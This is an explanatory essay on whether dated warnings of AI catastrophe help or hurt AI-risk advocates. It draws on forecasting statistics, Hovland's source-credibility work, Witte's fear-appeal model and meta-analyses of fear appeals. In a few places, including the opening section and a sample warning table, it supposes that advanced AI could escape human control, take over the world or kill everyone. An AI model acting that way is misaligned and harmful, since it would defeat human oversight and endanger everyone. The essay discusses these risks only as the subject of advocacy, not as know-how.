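# How alarming timeline claims affect the credibility of AI risk advocacy

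## What timeline claims say and what credibility means

AI risk advocacy is the effort to persuade the public and governments that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, and that they should act to prevent one. Some advocates worry that people could use AI to make weapons or attack computer networks. Others worry that AI systems could escape human control and, in the worst case, cause human extinction. Many also say when the danger may arrive, such as by 2027, before the end of the decade, or within a few years. Such a public claim is a dated warning. It is usually based on an AI timeline, a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability.

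Advocates disagree about whether giving dates helps their cause. A near date may prompt people to act who would otherwise put it off. It may also frighten people into avoiding the subject, or make the speaker look foolish if the year passes without the predicted event. Psychologists, forecasters and researchers on disaster warnings have gathered evidence on these effects, but it is easy to misread without being clear about what a given date refers to and what it means for an audience to stop believing someone.

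### Who warns whom

Some of the advocates are researchers who forecast AI progress or study how to keep AI systems under control. A prominent one is Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now works with the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. Others work for campaign groups. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation joined organizations as different as the Future of Life Institute, Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies in a letter asking the leaders of the US Senate for binding safety standards set by the government, not by AI companies (ARI, 2026).

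Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported that in July 2026, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop the means to pace AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the request.

These advocates speak to voters, legislators and agency officials, and the officials can sometimes act without a new law. Fortune (2026) reported that export controls had led Anthropic to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks.

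Advocates can warn about AI risk without giving a date. The groups that wrote to the Senate named no year for a catastrophe, and neither did the frontier lab employees in their open letter. The employees' letter, which thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, warned only of "a real risk" that AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it. Such caution has a drawback, since Fortune called the employees' language careful and slightly vague.

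### Four kinds of claim

There are at least four kinds of AI timeline prediction, but people on all sides tend to treat them as the same.

A capability date is a claim about when AI will be able to do something. In January 2025 Amodei said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord contrasts this with the view of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median forecast for the full automation of remote work was then 2045, meaning he gave it a 50% chance of happening by that year. Neither Amodei nor Erdil was predicting a disaster. A capability date can also pass without agreement on whether the forecast failed, because terms like artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans across the board, have no precise threshold. Ord compares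 this to hikers climbing into a cloud, who cannot say at which step they entered it, though at some point they are plainly inside.

A harm date is a claim about when AI will harm people, which takes more than the capability to do so. Somebody has to build the system, precautions have to fail, and the failure has to be bad enough. In September 2026 three Anthropic researchers, one of whom had just resigned, made claims of this kind within hours of each other, each for a different period. Jacob Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger put the chance above 10% within the next decade, and Samuel Marks wrote that it could happen in the next few years. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in the opening sentence of *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, combined the three into a warning about "this decade", although Hubinger's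 ten years run to 2036. Hubinger's figure also allows an almost 90% chance that nothing of the kind happens by then.

People who predict when AI will cause a catastrophe usually hope their warning will help prevent it. If governments listen and the precautions work, the catastrophe doesn't happen, and to a casual observer the warning looks like a false alarm.

An action deadline is the last date for doing something, and it can fall much earlier than the harm. Suppose that a catastrophe is unlikely before 2036 and that negotiating and enforcing a treaty takes eight years. Talks then have to begin by 2028, so even someone fairly relaxed about the technology has good reason to press for haste. In November 2026, for example, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to put AI safeguards in place within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards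 within a year* (2026). If the year ends with no safeguards, people will say that governments missed the deadline, and few will conclude that Guterres misjudged the technology. By contrast, someone who predicts a date for the harm itself is embarrassed if that date passes and the harm hasn't happened.

Finally, some dates belong to scenarios, which are stories about the future that lay out dated events to show how one might lead to another. The best known is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Eli Lifland, one of its writers, said in the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026) that vague statements are more likely to turn out true, but detail gives people specific hypotheses to work through, even if any particular one is unlikely. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has a chance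 of about 11%. Its writers can therefore expect it to be wrong somewhere, even if they believe that no equally detailed story is more likely.

### One forecast, three different years

Even a plain capability forecast, with no story around it, does not reduce to one year. Take an invented forecaster who, at the end of 2026, gives these chances for the arrival of AI that can do any desk job as well as a person:

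| Period | Chance that it arrives in this period | Chance that it has arrived by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5% | 5% |
| 2028 | 12% | 17% |
| 2029 | 16% | 33% |
| 2030 | 11% | 44% |
| 2031 | 8% | 52% |
| 2032–2035 | 18% | 70% |
| 2036–2045 | 15% | 85% |
| After 2045, or never | 15% | – |

Three different years can describe this same forecast. The most likely year, or mode, is 2029. The median is 2031, the year in which the running total passes 50%. If the forecaster tells a reporter that such AI could come "as early as 2028" and an editor puts 2028 in the title, that becomes the headline year, the one the public remembers.

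The forecaster is 83% confident that the headline year will pass without the event. The forecast also gives a 48% chance that the AI arrives after 2031, the median year, or never, and a 30% chance that it has not arrived by the end of 2035. Forecasters are well calibrated if the probabilities they state match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster made a hundred such forecasts about unrelated events, about 83 of the headline years would pass without the predicted event.

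If the event has not happened by the end of 2028, this forecaster should therefore lose little credibility. Suppose a skeptic had given it only a 2% chance by then, and a listener initially thought the two equally likely to have the better forecast. Bayes' rule would lower the listener's confidence in the forecaster from 50% to about 46%. Actual listeners may be less forgiving. In Forethought's essay, Ord suggests that almost everyone hears "4 years" as "between 3 and 5 years", and that most people take a named year as the moment when they may start complaining, but offers no survey to support this. The suggestion does fit some newspaper reports from early 2026 that Kokotajlo's group had pushed back its forecast. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the Guardian, the Independent and the Daily Mirror compared the group's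 old most likely year with a newer figure based on medians, so some of the delay they reported came only from the change of statistic. The group conceded that it had not displayed the comparable numbers very prominently.

The real forecast by Kokotajlo, a leading figure among those who expect AI to advance fast, has the same lopsided shape as the invented one. In the version that Forethought published, the mode for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord's median for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong is 2038, with a range from 3 to 100 years.

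So people can argue about timelines while agreeing on the probabilities. A campaigner can say that the forecast in the table gives a one-in-three chance within three years. A skeptic can reply that it will probably take longer, and both statements are correct readings of the same forecast.

### Expertise and trustworthiness

Credibility is the degree to which an audience believes that a speaker knows the subject and reports it sincerely. Because listeners make this judgment, the same person can be credible to one audience and not to another. The division into expertise and trustworthiness goes back to the psychologist Carl Hovland and a group at Yale in the 1950s. *The Effect of Top-Level Domains and Advertisements on Health Web Site Credibility* describes expertise as a communicator's qualifications or ability to know the truth about a topic. Trustworthiness is a judgment about whether the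 communicator wants to tell the truth or slant it for some gain.

Researchers have since added other components, most often goodwill. *There is not one public*, a study of how Americans see scientists who work on heat waves and salmonella, uses separate scales for competence, integrity and goodwill. The goodwill scale includes items such as "selfless" and "empathetic". The older pair is less detailed, but it covers most of what people dispute about AI warnings.

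The classic demonstration that the source matters is an experiment by Hovland and Weiss (1951), reported in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*. They gave Yale students short articles on four current controversies and attributed identical articles to different sources. Some students saw an article on whether anyone could yet build a practicable atomic submarine attributed to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the class had rated trustworthy. Others saw it attributed to the Soviet newspaper Pravda, which 1% had rated trustworthy. Students learned the facts about equally well from either kind of source, but trusted sources changed more opinions. Across the four topics, the net share of cases in which a reader moved toward the article's position was 23.0% with a trusted source and 6.6% with a distrusted one. Over the following weeks, the effect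 of distrust faded as readers came to remember the claims without their sources.

The main comparison rests on only 61 students. One of the four articles was itself a dated forecast, on whether television would reduce the number of movie theaters by 1955. On that topic the trusted source, Fortune magazine, had no advantage. The net change was 12.9% for Fortune and 16.7% for a movie-gossip columnist, a difference of about one student. On the submarine topic, the net change was 36.0% for Oppenheimer and zero for Pravda. With groups this small, the contrast between the two topics may be chance. The experiment also can't separate the effects of knowledge and candor, the two parts of credibility, because Oppenheimer presumably beat Pravda on both.

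People who warn about AI often have either expertise or motives that listeners trust, but not both. Company insiders have as strong a claim to expertise as almost anyone, because they have seen models that the public has not, but their motives are open to question. VandeHei and Allen report critics' charge that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favor them as incumbents. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) also discussed what the companies have to gain. A campaigner with no shares in an AI company avoids that suspicion but has never seen the unreleased models. Listeners can check very little of this for themselves. *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age* treats trust as dependence on someone else combined with vulnerability to risk, which is the position of a legislator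 who hears about systems that are not public.

When a predicted date passes without the event, it can damage trust in the speaker's competence or honesty. Some listeners will decide that the speaker did not understand the technology, others that the speaker never believed the date and used it to get attention. Showing the reasoning behind the date might restore trust in the speaker's competence, but it would do much less to restore trust in their honesty.

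An alarming timeline claim can damage the credibility of the speaker, the movement or the idea that the risk exists, and each can happen without the others. Forethought describes the danger that a named year will "come and go without incident", after which people write off those who mentioned it, or their wider community, as holding a discredited view. One senior Democrat in Congress told Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, that Coxon was wrong and that people who bring such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. Yet the same lawmaker agreed that Congress needs a better handle on AI and supported a select committee on it. A speaker who gets attention with a striking date can also damage the credibility of colleagues who never named a year.

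### The two expectations

Those who favor dated warnings expect urgency to move people to act. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a forum post by an advocate, argues that catastrophe is plausibly only a few years off, that the release of Fable 5 has briefly caught policymakers' attention, and that advocates should use the moment to "wake them up". This reasoning has some force for officials with fixed terms. "Around 2030" sounds like a successor's problem, but Forethought's breakdown of Kokotajlo's forecast gives a 28% chance of transformative AI within the current US presidential term. After the September warnings, one House member, Johnny Olszewski, told Solender that Congress should "act with urgency".

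The opposing expectation is that such warnings paralyze people or discredit whoever gives them. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues the first of these, saying that a story in which everyone dies offers nobody a role to play and leaves people "feeling powerless". The post cites a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, in which public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years while talk of extinction increased. This does not show that talk of extinction caused the fall, since people may have grown used to AI by using it. The figures also relate to talk of extinction in general, with or without a date. However, the post also credits the campaign group ControlAI with using the extinction message to win over more than a hundred British parliamentarians.

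A warning paralyzes people who believe it, but it discredits the speaker among people who never believed it or have stopped believing it. Kim Witte's extended parallel process model of 1992, the best-known theory of frightening messages, allows for both action and avoidance, depending largely on whether people think anything they do would work. Discredit can begin at once, as it did with the lawmaker who thought Coxon wrong, or only after the date has passed. That delay makes the two expectations hard to test against each other. A dated warning might help pass a law in 2027 and then lead people to stop listening to whoever issued it in 2031. A study that measures opinion the day after people read the warning would capture only part of the first effect and none of the second.

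## How frightening messages persuade or fail

A fear appeal is a message that describes a danger in order to persuade people to do something about it, such as a picture of diseased lungs on a cigarette pack. Most AI warnings are fear appeals too, although some recommend no action. Psychologists have run experiments on such messages since the 1950s, mostly about smoking, sex, driving and disease. They agree that a frightening message works better on people who think they can do something about the danger, but they disagree, sometimes sharply, about how it affects people who think they can't. Many of those who hear that AI may kill everyone probably belong to the second group.

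### Two judgments

*Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) describes the extended parallel process model (EPPM) as a sequence of two judgments. The listener first judges the threat, both how bad the harm would be (severity) and how likely it is to reach them (susceptibility). If the harm seems trivial or remote, the listener stops there and does nothing. One of Witte's examples is radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground and can cause lung cancer. In 1988, US health and environmental authorities said that 80 million households should test for it. The test was simple and inexpensive, but few people tested, because they tended to assume that their own homes had less radon than average.

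A listener who feels threatened then judges whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy). If the message covers neither point, people rely on past experience and what they already believe. The strength of their response depends on the threat, while their judgment of efficacy determines whether they address the danger or only their fear. People who think the remedy is adequate change their attitudes, make plans and act (danger control), while the rest respond in ways that make them feel better but don't reduce the danger (fear control).

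Danger control is easy to recognize, as when someone at risk of skin cancer puts on sunscreen. Fear control takes more forms. People may avoid the subject, deny that it matters, or become hostile to whoever raised it. Witte measured denial by asking students whether a message about AIDS was "overblown," "exaggerated" or "boring," and measured hostility by asking whether it was meant to manipulate their feelings.

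Critics of AI warnings use the same words, but they may do so because they have examined the evidence and found it weak, not because they are frightened. Under the model, showing critics a remedy that works should make the complaint fade if it comes from fear, but should make little difference if they simply find the evidence weak. The senior Democrat in Congress who thought Jacob Coxon's warning wrong nevertheless supported a select committee on AI, which is hard to explain as avoidance.

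Witte uses the term "critical point" for the level of threat at which people switch from danger control to fear control. People who are very confident in the remedy never reach this point, so more threat only makes them more ready to act, while people with no confidence in the remedy reach it at once. For everyone in between, a stronger warning helps until the danger suddenly seems insurmountable and they give up. If this is right, a campaigner could ruin a moderately effective warning by making it more vivid.

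To predict which side of the critical point a person is on, Witte proposed a formula:

discriminating value = standardized perceived efficacy − standardized perceived threat

A positive value predicts danger control and a negative value predicts fear control. In Witte's example, which uses raw questionnaire scores, someone who scores 22 on threat and 7 on efficacy gets −15 (7 minus 22). If efficacy rises to 23 and threat stays the same, the value becomes +1. In a pilot study of 40 students, those with positive values had more favorable attitudes toward condoms but did not differ significantly from the others in their intention to use them.

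A campaigner can use the formula to rank the members of an audience, but not to tell whether a warning has become too frightening. The formula standardizes both scores, which means it expresses each as a distance from the group's average. Both scores therefore average zero, and so does the difference between them. As a result, roughly half of any group will come out negative, however hopeful or desperate the group is as a whole. Witte's two pilot studies fit this pattern, with splits of 20 to 19 and 78 to 67.

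### Where the model came from

The idea that fear can turn people against a message predates the EPPM. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, Janis and Feshbach in 1953 identified three defensive reactions: people stopped paying attention, became aggressive toward the communicator, or shut the message out by forgetting it or playing down the threat. Janis and others later proposed that persuasion rises with fear up to a moderate level and then falls.

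The distinction between controlling the danger and controlling the fear comes from Howard Leventhal's 1970 parallel process model. The four beliefs come from Ronald Rogers's protection motivation theory, first published in 1975. *Threat, efficacy, and the ambivalent role of COVID-19 news* (2026) explains that Rogers grouped severity and susceptibility into an appraisal of the threat, and response efficacy and self-efficacy into an appraisal of one's ability to cope.

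In *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals*, Witte (1992) combined these theories, restored fear to the explanation, and added a rule for when people act on a warning and when they reject it. In Witte's model, people act because they judge the danger serious and the remedy effective, while fear itself leads them to reject the message. An advocate who follows the model would therefore try to convince listeners of the danger without trying to terrify them.

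### An AI warning, sentence by sentence

The Communication Initiative, a network for people in development communication, phrases the four beliefs as questions a listener might ask: Is it serious? Can it happen to me? Does the response work? Can I do it? The warning below is invented, but readers of AI news will recognize its parts.

| Sentence | Belief it affects |
|---|---|
| "Within a few years, companies may build AI that outperforms people at everything." | Susceptibility |
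| "If such a system escaped our control, it could kill every human being." | Severity |
| "No country and no family would be safe." | Susceptibility |
| "The companies admit that they do not know how to control it." | Raises susceptibility, lowers response efficacy |
| "Competition prevents any of them from stopping." | Raises susceptibility, lowers response efficacy |
| "Governments must agree to halt development before it is too late." | None: recommends an action |
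| "Call your representative today." | None: recommends an action |

Five of the seven sentences make the threat seem worse. The other two recommend something but give no reason to think that a halt would hold or that legislators act on phone calls. A recommendation alone does not count as efficacy information. In *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) classified the messages from 84 papers and recorded response efficacy as absent if a message did not link the recommended behavior to a successful outcome.

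The writer includes the sentences about control and competition to show that the danger is real, but they also imply that the obvious remedies fail. A doctor can describe lung cancer in detail without casting doubt on the value of quitting smoking. An AI risk advocate has a harder job, because the argument that AI is dangerous rests largely on the claim that nobody yet knows how to make it safe.

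The writer could add that governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and that the layer is recovering. By analogy, this would support response efficacy, the belief that the proposed action can work. A skeptic could answer that industry found substitutes for those chemicals and that nothing similar exists for advanced AI, so the example helps only if the reader accepts the comparison. It is easier to support self-efficacy, the reader's belief that they can take the action, because the writer can print the telephone number and mention that the call takes two minutes.

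According to Witte, risk messages often lack the part about efficacy, which may be a key reason why people react badly to them. The three Anthropic researchers' warnings of September 2026 had the same gap, since they covered only the threat. The employees' open letter of July 2026 included a request that a government could act on, but it described the danger mildly. Someone who followed the news could therefore have read about the threat and the remedy in separate messages, months apart. The LessWrong post's complaint that stories of extinction offer nobody a role to play was in effect about missing self-efficacy.

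### Four attempts to add up the evidence

Meta-analyses of fear appeals pool the results of many studies and usually report *d*, the difference between the average score of people who saw the frightening message and that of a comparison group, measured in standard deviations. If *d* is 0.3, the average person who saw the message scored higher than about 62% of the comparison group, where 50% would mean no effect.

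The first of four important meta-analyses, Witte and Allen's *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), fits the EPPM closely. It found that strong fear appeals persuaded people better than weak ones. Strong fear combined with a high-efficacy message changed behavior most, while strong fear with a low-efficacy message produced the most defensive responses. For this result, Witte and Allen sorted messages into two levels of threat and two of efficacy. As Bigsby and Albarracín later pointed out, a message could count as high in efficacy if it had either kind of efficacy information, so the comparison cannot show which kind produced the effect.

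Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, included only experiments that measured behavior and that varied threat independently of efficacy, meaning people's confidence that they can deal with the danger. Six studies qualified. Threat changed behavior only when efficacy was high (*d* = 0.31), and efficacy changed behavior only when threat was high (*d* = 0.71). When efficacy was low, threat appeared to make behavior worse, though the result fell just short of statistical significance. One of the three researchers explained in a post on Sciencer (2016) that the criteria were strict because a study can show whether fear works only if it also raises efficacy.

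The largest of the four, *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), reached a more favorable conclusion. It covered 248 samples totaling 27,372 people and found an average effect of *d* = 0.29 on attitudes, intentions and behavior combined. Messages with an efficacy statement had a larger effect (0.43) than those without one (0.21), but both effects were positive. The analysis identified no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

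Fear appeals worked better when they recommended a one-time action, such as getting vaccinated (an effect size of 0.43), than when they recommended a habit (0.21). In AI advocacy, a single call to a legislator is a one-time action, unlike years of campaigning. The effect was 0.34 in the 145 samples of university students but only 0.14 in the 45 samples from the general population. The margins of error overlap, so this difference may be due to chance, but a campaigner addressing the public should probably expect the lower figure.

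Tannenbaum and colleagues also compared high fear with moderate fear, using 21 samples from studies with at least three levels of fear. On average, the extra fear made no difference (*d* = −0.05, with a margin of error of about 0.3). There could still be a critical point, since extra fear might help confident people and harm less confident people by the same amount. But one included study, by Chu (1966), reported separate results for low, medium and high efficacy, and high fear had its greatest advantage over moderate fear in the low-efficacy group (*d* = 1.06), which is the opposite of what Witte's model predicts.

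Bigsby and Albarracín tried to separate the two kinds of efficacy. They pooled 158 comparisons with 19,736 people, counting only effects on intentions and behavior. Frightening messages did better when they included information that the remedy works (0.35) than when they did not (0.18). Information that people are able to carry out the remedy (self-efficacy) made no detectable difference (0.29 with it, 0.31 without). This is a problem for the EPPM, which requires both. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because researchers almost always add both kinds of information at once. Only one of the 84 papers varied self-efficacy information by itself. The analysis is also not an independent check on Tannenbaum and colleagues, because it includes more than half of their samples.

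### Why researchers disagree about backfire

Kok, Peters and colleagues (2017) argued that frightening people changes their behavior only in rare circumstances. Seven groups of researchers replied in the same journal in 2018. In *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour?*, Malouff (2018) reduced the argument to two premises: that no convincing experiment shows fear works on people with low self-efficacy, and that smokers have low self-efficacy for quitting.

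Both sides used much of the same literature, and they disagree partly because they selected studies from it differently. Including only six studies allows a clean test of whether the effects of threat and efficacy depend on each other, but one unusual study can change the result. Including 248 samples gives a stable average, but of experiments that differ greatly. That average also doesn't establish why some messages did better than others, because researchers did not randomly assign efficacy statements across the whole literature, and the messages that had them may have been better in other ways.

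The results also depend on which outcome is measured. Peters and colleagues counted only behavior, whereas most samples in the larger meta-analysis measured attitudes or intentions, which are easier to shift. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that messages stressing severity alone had a clear effect on attitudes and intentions, but they could not rule out that the effect on behavior was zero. Many people who agree that AI is dangerous and intend to write to their representative will presumably never do so.

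A message that omits efficacy information differs from one that tells people the remedy is poor, but most researchers have treated the two alike. In a 1987 study of exercise, Wurtele and Maddux gave some women a frightening message with no efficacy information, and their intentions improved a great deal (*d* = 1.42). The women presumably knew already that exercise is healthy and that they could do it. In a study of bulimia, Smalec and Klingle told some people that asking for help would probably be difficult and others that it would be easy. The more frightening message made the first group less likely to seek help (*d* = −0.60) and the second group much more likely to (*d* = 1.40). Each of the groups in these studies had 40 people or fewer, so the exact figures are unreliable. Tannenbaum and colleagues still classed both the exercise message and the discouraging bulimia message as messages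 without an efficacy statement.

Bigsby and Albarracín analyzed the categories separately. Frightening messages that disparaged the remedy still had a small positive effect on average (0.23). Those that told people they would find the remedy hard to carry out had an effect of 0.09, which was indistinguishable from zero. Even these messages, then, did not backfire on average. But there were only 17 comparisons of the first kind and ten of the second, because researchers think it unethical to discourage people from protecting their health. AI warnings regularly include such discouraging information, so the evidence most relevant to them is also the most limited.

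By the end of the 2018 exchange, both camps accepted that threatening messages have at best small effects on people with low efficacy, unless something raises that efficacy. They still disagreed about whether the effect on such people is weak or negative. The pooled results favor a weak effect but do not rule out a negative one for particular messages or audiences.

The meta-analyses also don't measure whether people thought less of the person who had frightened them, which AI advocates care about. Tannenbaum and colleagues counted a message as a failure if it worsened people's attitudes, intentions or behavior concerning the risk or the recommended action. Witte and Allen did count defensive responses, and their result is compatible with the more optimistic findings, since a message can annoy part of an audience and still persuade on average. Advocates might therefore raise concern about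 AI and damage their own reputation with the same warning.

Newer experiments have mostly disappointed both sides. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* (Moussaoui, Claxton and Desrichard, 2021) tested a Red Cross course on preventing chronic disease with 230 people in Mexico and Chile. Some saw only the threatening videos, and others also received practical advice, either before or after the videos. The three versions did not differ significantly in their effects. The groups were large enough to detect a medium-sized effect, but the study could easily have missed one as small as those in the meta-analyses.

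In *Are Fear Campaigns Effective for Increasing Adherence to COVID-Related Mitigation Measures?* (2022), about 370 people read articles that differed in how threatening they were. The more threatening article raised perceived threat only slightly, from 16.5 to 16.9 on the study's scale, and did not raise intentions to follow the measures. People who have lived through a pandemic may be hard to frighten further, and the same could soon be true of people who read about AI every day.

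Studies of fear appeals still rarely measure behavior. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (2024) reviewed 54 articles, 42 of them published since 2020. Fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated, and in that study adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference.

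### From one person's health to a country's laws

Nearly all of this research is about things people can do for themselves. A smoker can lower their own risk by quitting, whatever other people do, but a voter worried about AI depends on laws, companies and foreign governments for protection. Voters' belief that they can call a legislator is therefore only a small part of believing that the danger can be averted.

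Collective efficacy and political efficacy also matter. Collective efficacy is the belief that a group can achieve its aims by acting together. Political efficacy is the belief that one can take part in politics and that those in power respond to people who do. Someone may be quite sure they can sign a petition and still have little collective or political efficacy.

Suppose a voter is 90% sure of being able to make the call, and sees a 10% chance that enough others will do the same, a 30% chance that the government would then act, and a 50% chance that its action would prevent the disaster. Multiplied together, these give the whole effort about a 1.4% chance of success. Making the call effortless, so that the 90% becomes 100%, raises this to 1.5%. Convincing the voter that many others are joining in, so that the 10% becomes 40%, raises it to 5.4%. Few voters do such sums, and one voter's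 call would contribute very little to the total. But the example suggests why a petition link at the end of a terrifying article may do little for a reader's sense of control.

Bigsby and Albarracín's main result was that people need to hear that the recommended response works. That means something different for AI, where it would include evidence that other people will take part, that governments will act, and that the measure would make the technology safer. An advocate can't supply all this in a sentence, and some of it is uncertain.

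Neither of the two largest meta-analyses classified messages by collective or political efficacy. Their closest results, for environmental and social topics, differ. Tannenbaum and colleagues found an effect of 0.24 in 13 samples, while Bigsby and Albarracín found 0.06 in 11 comparisons on the environment, against 0.55 for cancer. The results may differ because Bigsby and Albarracín left out attitudes, and frightening messages about shared problems may change what people think more than what they do. With so few studies, the difference could also be due to chance in which ones were included.

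Researchers have begun to apply the EPPM to risks that are partly private and partly political. *Efficacy and Threat Language in PFAS Messaging* (2026) concerns PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals that contaminate drinking water. People can know that PFAS are harmful but remain unconcerned because they think their own water is clean. If they become frightened and see no solution, they may avoid thinking about the problem. But a household can buy a water filter, and it has no equivalent protection against AI risk.

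Witte's model fits political action badly in one respect. Witte suggested that people who live next to a nuclear reactor may control their fear by denying the danger, by ignoring the reactor or "through angry protests." This treats protest as a way of managing fear instead of dealing with the threat, but protest is one of the few things residents can do that might get the reactor shut down. Anyone who used Witte's categories to test AI warnings would have to count a warning as a failure if it made people angry at AI companies, even if that anger led them to demand regulation. The classification is doubtful even for private behavior. Moussaoui and colleagues mention a study in four countries in which smokers who reacted more strongly against warning labels were slightly more likely to try to quit.

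Witte notes that after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, European authorities tried to reassure people that their own reactors were safe. In a poll near two French nuclear power stations, only 11% wanted information about the risk of accidents, while 40% wanted to know what measures would protect the public if one occurred. The poll did not measure collective efficacy, but it suggests that people who live with a danger they cannot remove by themselves want to know what the authorities will do.

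Legislators can introduce a bill, hold a hearing or question a minister, so fewer things have to go right for their actions to count than for a voter's. The EPPM therefore suggests that the same frightening message could discourage the public but move officials to act. This is consistent with the contrast in the LessWrong post between the public's falling concern and ControlAI's success with British parliamentarians. The contrast doesn't confirm the explanation, because nobody has measured efficacy in both groups, and the parliamentarians heard the message from campaigners who made a specific request.

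## What a near date adds to a warning

Suppose two campaigners describe the same AI catastrophe, put its probability at 10% and call for the same treaty. One says it could happen by the end of 2030, and the other says by the end of 2060. If similar audiences react differently, the date is the reason. Under Witte's model, the earlier date should make people feel more exposed to the danger, but it may also make them doubt that a treaty could come in time.

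### A closer danger and a slower remedy

A nearer date makes the catastrophe more likely to reach the listener (susceptibility) without changing how bad it would be (severity). A 70-year-old can regard a catastrophe in 2060 as somebody else's problem. A nearer date also means a higher yearly risk for the same total probability. If the risk is constant from the end of 2026, a 10% chance by the end of 2030 works out at about 2.6% a year, compared with about 0.3% for a 10% chance by the end of 2060.

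Tannenbaum and colleagues found that messages that stressed susceptibility but not severity changed people's intentions and behavior but not their attitudes. If a near date works the same way, it should affect what people do more than what they think. But a date only implies that readers are personally at risk, while a high-susceptibility message states it outright.

Laws and treaties take years, and a near date leaves little time for them. People who hear a spread of probabilities as one early date will think such slow remedies more hopeless than the forecast implies. The invented forecaster from the first section gave a 17% chance that AI could do any desk job by the end of 2028, and a 70% chance by the end of 2035. Suppose safeguards must be in force before such AI arrives, and work on them starts at the end of 2026. A law that takes two years then has an 83% chance of being in time, and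 a treaty that takes nine years has a 30% chance. Someone who remembers only the headline year, 2028, will conclude that the law arrives at the last minute and the treaty seven years late.

A near date does less damage to the case for measures that governments can take quickly, such as export controls. For slow measures, it can raise the perceived threat and lower the perceived efficacy at the same time. If Witte is right, a campaigner could push listeners past the critical point by moving the year closer, without describing the danger more vividly.

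### Roundworms and a pill

An early experiment on the timing of a danger, reported in *Fear arousal, efficacy, and imminency* (Chu, 1966), divided 1,204 schoolchildren into 18 experimental and two control groups. The experimental groups heard different versions of a talk about roundworms, which live in the human gut, and about a drug against them. The versions differed in how much the children stood to lose, how likely the loss was, how soon it would come and how well the drug worked. More children wanted to take the drug when the talk described a larger loss, a more likely loss or a more effective drug. Chu concluded only that the effects of timing needed further study.

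*Anticipated Efficacy and Difficulty of Action* (Stern, 1970) reports that Chu told the children the drug cured 30%, 60% or 90% of cases. Those who heard 30% expressed less worry about roundworms than the others, and the difference was larger after the more frightening talks. A near AI date might similarly make people less worried if they think it leaves no time for a remedy.

That looks like fear control, and fewer children wanted the drug when it was less effective. But that may only be because it was less likely to cure them.

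The experiment could not show what happens when a near date makes the remedy less effective. Chu set the cure rate separately from the timing, so the pill was equally good for children who expected to fall ill soon and those who expected to fall ill later. A treaty, however, becomes less useful the sooner the danger arrives.

### Construal level theory and climate change

Construal level theory, a more general psychological theory about distance, holds that people think about distant things in abstract terms and near things in concrete terms. *Regulating Emotional Responses to Climate Change* lists four kinds of distance: temporal, spatial, social and hypothetical. A reader may therefore associate AI in 2060 with the future of humanity, and AI in 2028 with whether to finish an accounting degree.

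The theory doesn't imply that a nearer date is always better. *Hand in Hand*, a study of public support for climate measures, argues that nearby effects make people readier to take personal action, whereas support for a policy is more abstract and fits better with a distant view of the effects. The study dealt with distance in space, but if the argument also holds for time, a near AI date might lead people to retrain or move their savings without making them more supportive of a treaty.

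Another difficulty is that a date people find implausible makes the event seem sooner but less likely, and according to the theory, unlikely events also feel distant.

Experiments on timing have found small effects. *Disentangling the Effects of Temporal Framing*, a meta-analysis with 6,808 participants, compared messages that stressed the near or distant consequences of a behavior. Near consequences were slightly more persuasive, with a correlation of 0.066 (a *d* of about 0.13). This means the average person who read about near consequences would score higher than about 55% of those who read about distant ones. The advantage appeared in perceived risk and intentions, but not in attitudes or behavior. It was stronger when the messages gave specific points in time, which is some encouragement for advocates who name years. It was also stronger in campaigns against smoking and drinking, where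 people can protect themselves without waiting for a law.

Climate change is a better comparison in that respect, because people depend on governments to deal with it. Rickard, Yang and Schuldt (2016), in *Here and now, there and then*, tested the effect of "departure dates," the dates after which a place's climate will be unlike anything in its recorded past. *The Psychological Distance and Climate Change* reports that 376 people in New York State and Singapore, most of them around 20 years old, read one of six short stories, which set the departure date in 2020, 2047 or 2066 and the place in New York City or Singapore. The effect on support for climate policy depended on people's politics, and the timing and place mattered for American conservatives. An average over everyone could therefore hide an effect on one political group. But only about 30 people in each country read any one story,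 so the finding needs repeating.

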